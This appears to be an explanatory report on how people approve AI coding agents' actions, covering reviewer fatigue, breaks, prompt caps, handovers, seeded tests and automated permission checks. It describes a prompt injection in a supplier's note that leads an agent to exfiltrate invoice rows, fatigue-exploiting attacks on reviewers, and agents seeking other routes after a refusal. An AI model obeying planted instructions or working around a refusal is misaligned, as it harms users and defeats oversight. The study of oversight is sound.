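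Breaks take a lot of time for each additional dangerous action they stop. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, raising the catch rate from 6.5 to 14 percent stops one more dangerous action in every 13,300 prompts. That requires about 530 breaks, or 44 hours of rest at five minutes each. An employer might gladly give that much time to protect a customer database, but not a folder of temporary files.

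All of this assumes that rest reverses the decline, which Anthropic's study did not test. The Economist's *The dangers of decision fatigue* offers some evidence that breaks change how people decide on requests. It describes credit officers at a bank who approved about 40 percent of requests. Their approval rate fell between 11 a.m. and 2 p.m., as lunch approached, and picked up after 3 p.m., although the bank's system allocated the requests more or less at random. The officers seem to have fallen back on refusing when they were tired. Someone who approves an agent's actions would fall back on allowing them, which would be more dangerous. But the lunch breaks were not assigned at random, and the time of day may explain part of the recovery.

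### Slow the prompts down

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 agent actions each, half of which broke the user's instructions. The median decision took 16 seconds with an ordinary prompt and 33 seconds with a screen that showed the user's instructions, the history of the files involved and the consequence of the action.

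At the median of 33 seconds per decision, a person working without a pause can answer 1.8 prompts a minute. A cap of one or two a minute would therefore leave time to read each prompt, but six a minute, the rate that one practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained of, would not. One a minute is safer, because half of the decisions took longer than 33 seconds and the cap is extrapolated from sessions of about 20 minutes with unpaid volunteers.

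Limiting how many approval prompts a reviewer handles is easier than limiting how many bags an airport screener checks, because an agent can wait, while a passenger may miss a flight. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for checking AI systems before and after release, treats reviewer overload as itself a reason to escalate, since a signal that nobody reviews is not being monitored. The organisation has to decide in advance which agents will wait. Otherwise the reviewer will feel pressure to clear the queue by approving the requests in it.

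### What should reviewers do away from the prompts?

Based on the laboratory evidence on second tasks, a reviewer should not spend time away from approvals on another search for rare problems, such as reading a different agent's logs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests alternating between doing the same work with AI and without it. A person who reviews a coding agent would spend part of the day writing code by hand, which is a different kind of task and maintains the skill they need to judge the agent's commands. It is unknown whether this switch restores the reviewer's ability to detect problems.

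Yu and colleagues also recommend rotation, but because reviewers in their data became more lenient as they did more agent reviews. The calendar date made little difference. They suggest limiting each person's share of the agents' pull requests and having someone else check long runs of consecutive approvals.

Moving a reviewer from one agent to another may not help. Among reviewers who had dealt with several agents, approval rates rose by 9 to 10 percentage points for Copilot, Codex and Devin alike. The samples were small, but the similar increases suggest that reviewers who become lenient with one agent are also lenient with the next. Nobody has measured whether a few weeks away from agents makes a reviewer strict again.

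Time away can also make reviewers less effective when they return. Fortune (2026) reports research from the University of Texas at Austin in which short, undemanding pauses raised workers' productivity, while lunch breaks lowered it afterward. The researchers think people disengage over lunch and then have to find their place again. The research measured productivity rather than detection, but finding one's place matters a great deal when judging an agent's actions.

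### Handing over the context

Hossain and colleagues give an example of an action that looks harmless to anyone who has just arrived. A user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. Only someone who knows the original restriction and where the file's contents came from can see the problem.

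Their experiment gives an idea of how much this knowledge helps. The next table shows the results for four versions of the prompt, with 20 people and 240 decisions per version. Sensitivity (d′) is calculated from the pooled rates, with refusing an unsafe action counted as a hit and refusing a legitimate one as a false alarm.

| What the reviewer sees | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | d′ | Median time |
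|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 23 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 33 s |

The second row roughly corresponds to a reviewer who takes over without notes, and the third to one who inherits the instructions and a log. Most of the improvement came from the added facts. The further gain from spelling out the consequence could be due to chance, because the credible interval for the adjusted difference runs from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. More information also made the work more demanding, and these volunteers made only 12 decisions each, so it is unclear whether they would have kept reading for hours.

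A good handover would therefore include the user's restrictions in their own words, the files the agent has touched and where their contents came from, and any action that an earlier reviewer refused. Refusals matter because, as Salerno and colleagues note, agents tend to look for another route after one. It would be simpler still to change reviewers between agent tasks, letting a reviewer's turn run a few minutes over if necessary. This advice follows from the experiment, but nobody has tested it on shift changes.

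### How many people does a schedule need?

A post that must never be empty needs this many people on duty:

people per post = (time on + time off) / time on

The European airport pattern of 20 minutes on and 10 off requires 30 / 20 = 1.5 people per post, so three people can cover two posts. The American pattern of 30 minutes on and about 60 off requires three people per post. If each reviewer spends two minutes reading the handover before taking over, the European figure rises to 32 / 20 = 1.6.

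Limiting the number of prompts in a spell can require more staff than limiting its length in minutes. Twenty-five prompts at 33 seconds each take about 14 minutes, so with a ten-minute break after each spell, every post needs about 1.7 people. At 16 seconds each, the prompts take under seven minutes and every post needs 2.5 people. Employers who want to set breaks by prompt count therefore have another reason to slow the prompts down.

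The real cost is lower if people do useful work while off the post. With three people on the American pattern, two are always available for other duties, so the post uses only one person's labour plus the handovers. If they rest instead, the employer pays for all their time off the post. The laboratory evidence favours rest over most second tasks, but at 1.5 people per post many employers will choose the useful work.

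### Seeded tests

A seeded test for an approver is a fake dangerous prompt, like the one in Anthropic's study. It serves the same purpose as the threat images that airports insert into X-rays of bags. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes that an approver who misses a test should take a break, rotate to another task or be retrained. Reid and colleagues want organisations to compare what people catch under a normal workload with what they catch when they have enough time.

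A missed test is a poor trigger for a break if even fresh reviewers miss most tests. At a catch rate of 17 percent, a fresh reviewer misses 83 tests in 100, and a reviewer whose rate has fallen to 5 percent misses 95, so a rule of one break per missed test would send both to rest after most tests. To tell the two apart with reasonable confidence (5 percent false alarms and 80 percent power), an employer would need about 45 tests of the same person in the same state. If 2 percent of prompts are tests, as in the airport trial of longer sessions, that means about 2,250 prompts.

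The rule makes more sense for reviewers who catch most tests. Someone with an 87 percent catch rate, like the airport screeners, misses two in a row less than 2 percent of the time. If their rate drops to 60 percent, they miss two in a row 16 percent of the time. Until approvers reach a rate like the screeners', an employer would learn more by pooling test results across the whole team to find how many prompts approvers can review before detection falls, and could then set a fixed limit there.

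Tests may also help directly by reminding reviewers to expect dangerous prompts. But they are a form of surveillance, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that employers may reuse the data to judge performance. Reviewers might then learn to recognise the tests, or refuse anything doubtful to protect their score. Recording refusals of harmless actions as well as approvals of dangerous ones would at least reveal excessive refusals.

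### Developers who approve their own agents

A developer can take a break at any time, since the agent will wait, but it is hard to get them to take one. A tool that locked them out for ten minutes after 25 prompts would delay their work, and they could avoid the delay by turning off the prompts, so enforced breaks could easily increase automatic approval. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users have at some time skipped all permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* identifies automatic approval as a factor in 80 of the 290 reports it analyses, and attributes it to people facing hundreds of prompts a session.

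Milder measures carry less risk. A tool could count prompts and suggest a pause when the agent finishes a step, or hold back its least urgent requests until that point. It could also stop treating a run of approvals as a reason to ask less often. Salerno and colleagues note that repeated approval may come from habit or tiredness, which makes it weak evidence that the user wants to grant wider permission. A second person could decide on the few actions that could do serious damage. That would also satisfy the advice in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that whoever approves an action should not benefit from it.

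Many experienced developers no longer answer prompts one by one. Wu and colleagues cite usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Their job resembles Mackworth's clock test more than approving prompts does, because the agent no longer waits for them and a dangerous action goes ahead unless they notice it in time. The experiments on rest may therefore apply better to these developers than to other people who supervise agents. But developers usually do other work while the agent runs, and Wu and colleagues note that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy.

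### Can asking more often make approval less safe?

*Oversight Has a Capacity* uses a simulation to argue that it can. In the model, an automated guard gives each action a risk score, allows those below a threshold and sends the rest to a person. That person's reliability, the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on how many they have already reviewed:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

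Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 reviews, loses two percentage points with each further review, and stays at 20 percent from the 65th onwards.

If the guard asks about too few actions, it lets dangerous ones through itself. If it asks about too many, the reviewer is worn out by the time some of the dangerous ones arrive. The safest setting lies somewhere in between:

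| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Let through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the same model, an attacker could exploit fatigue by burying one malicious action among routine ones. With a capacity of 25 and a guard that sends 88 percent of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 routine actions are enough to give the malicious one a 40 percent chance of approval. A guard that sends 26 percent does not tire the reviewer until the attacker has added about 100.

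The 125 hand-labelled actions are real examples of what coding agents do, but the reviewer is invented. A language model supplied most of the risk scores. Turan, who wrote the paper, acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve. About two thirds of the actions needed approval or blocking, far more than in ordinary use, so workplaces can't use 64 to 72 percent as a target.

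The simulated reviewer also never takes a break. If a break reset the count of reviews to zero, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 could check all 125 actions perfectly by taking four breaks, and asking for approval of every action would become the safest policy. The case for asking less therefore depends partly on how well breaks work, which the model leaves out. However, in the model a fresh reviewer catches everything, and Anthropic's testers fell far short of that.

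### Asking less often

The main alternative to resting reviewers is to send them fewer prompts. Reid and colleagues recommend sorting actions by risk, so that low-risk, reversible actions proceed automatically and people see only the rest. On the illustrative curve above, a reviewer who sees 20 prompts instead of 200 would catch 14.6 percent of the dangerous ones among them, slightly more than with seven perfect breaks. Even if the sorting let half of all dangerous actions proceed without review, the reviewer would catch 7.3 percent of the total, compared with 6.5 percent for someone who worked through all 200 prompts.

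Sorting fails when the risk is not visible in a single action, as with the file for the auditor. People also disagree about what is risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, one of three simulated reviewers with different attitudes called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and another called only 45 safe. Users who write their own rules often make them far too broad. Anthropic found that 43 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had allowed programs such as Python to run without asking for approval, which in practice permits almost any command.

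Fewer prompts did not make people more careful in Yan's experiment. One group judged all 18 actions, and a second group judged only the ten that a model considered doubtful. Those ten included all seven actions that went beyond the user's request, so 70 percent of the actions the second group saw were bad. The second group also had more time for each action, about 12 seconds instead of eight, but it blocked 53.9 percent of the bad actions, compared with 59.6 percent in the group that judged everything.

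A third group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules in advance and blocked only 39.6 percent. Most of their rules required the agent to ask for approval, and when it did, they approved two thirds of the actions that went too far. Some people joined this group after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison less reliable. The experiment's 18 prompts were also too few to cause the decline that Anthropic saw after 50, so the results provide little evidence on whether sorting would protect people in long sessions.

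Another way to reduce approval requests is to have people approve whole plans or finished batches of work. Claude Code users seem to engage more with plans than with prompts to approve single actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* favours batches because people can judge related actions together. But after a user approves a plan, the agent may depart from it or read hidden instructions on a web page. Reviewing a finished batch lets people see what the agent did, but too late to prevent harm from irreversible actions, so it suits code changes much better than payments or deletions.

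Reviewing a batch well also takes more than attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents' work ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. A break would not have helped them know what to check.

The third option is an automated check. Anthropic made one the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it is now the built-in starting mode in the terminal and VS Code. Users can still choose to approve actions themselves. The check had an 89 percent catch rate in Anthropic's study, a far larger improvement over manual approval than any break schedule in the table above could provide.

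The same study suggests that having a person review the commands that the check allows would add little. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or 5 percent, so using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943 out of 1,053. They refused 15 percent of the commands that the check blocked, so the commands it misses may also be harder for people to recognise. A reviewer who saw only a few prompts, with the consequences explained, might do better than these testers.

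Automated checks have weaknesses that rest cannot fix either. An attacker who finds a gap can use it repeatedly. The check still missed 7 percent of attacks in adversarial tests by Apollo Research, a safety company, after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic's other alternative is a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent can do little harm. It doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of each command, but someone has to configure it for every new thing the agent needs to do.

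People who rarely have to decide may also get worse at it. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and a user who then has to answer prompts will be rested but perhaps out of practice. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a proportion of decisions for people so that they keep the skill. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

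If companies follow this advice, a dedicated reviewer may have too little work to tire them. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses the automated check, about 10 percent of sessions include a blocked action. If each of those sessions sent one action to a central reviewer, 1,000 sessions would produce 100 decisions, or 55 minutes of work at 33 seconds each. If those decisions were spread over a day, the reviewer would hardly need a session limit. If all 100 arrived in the same hour, a cap of one prompt a minute would leave 40 waiting at the end of the hour.
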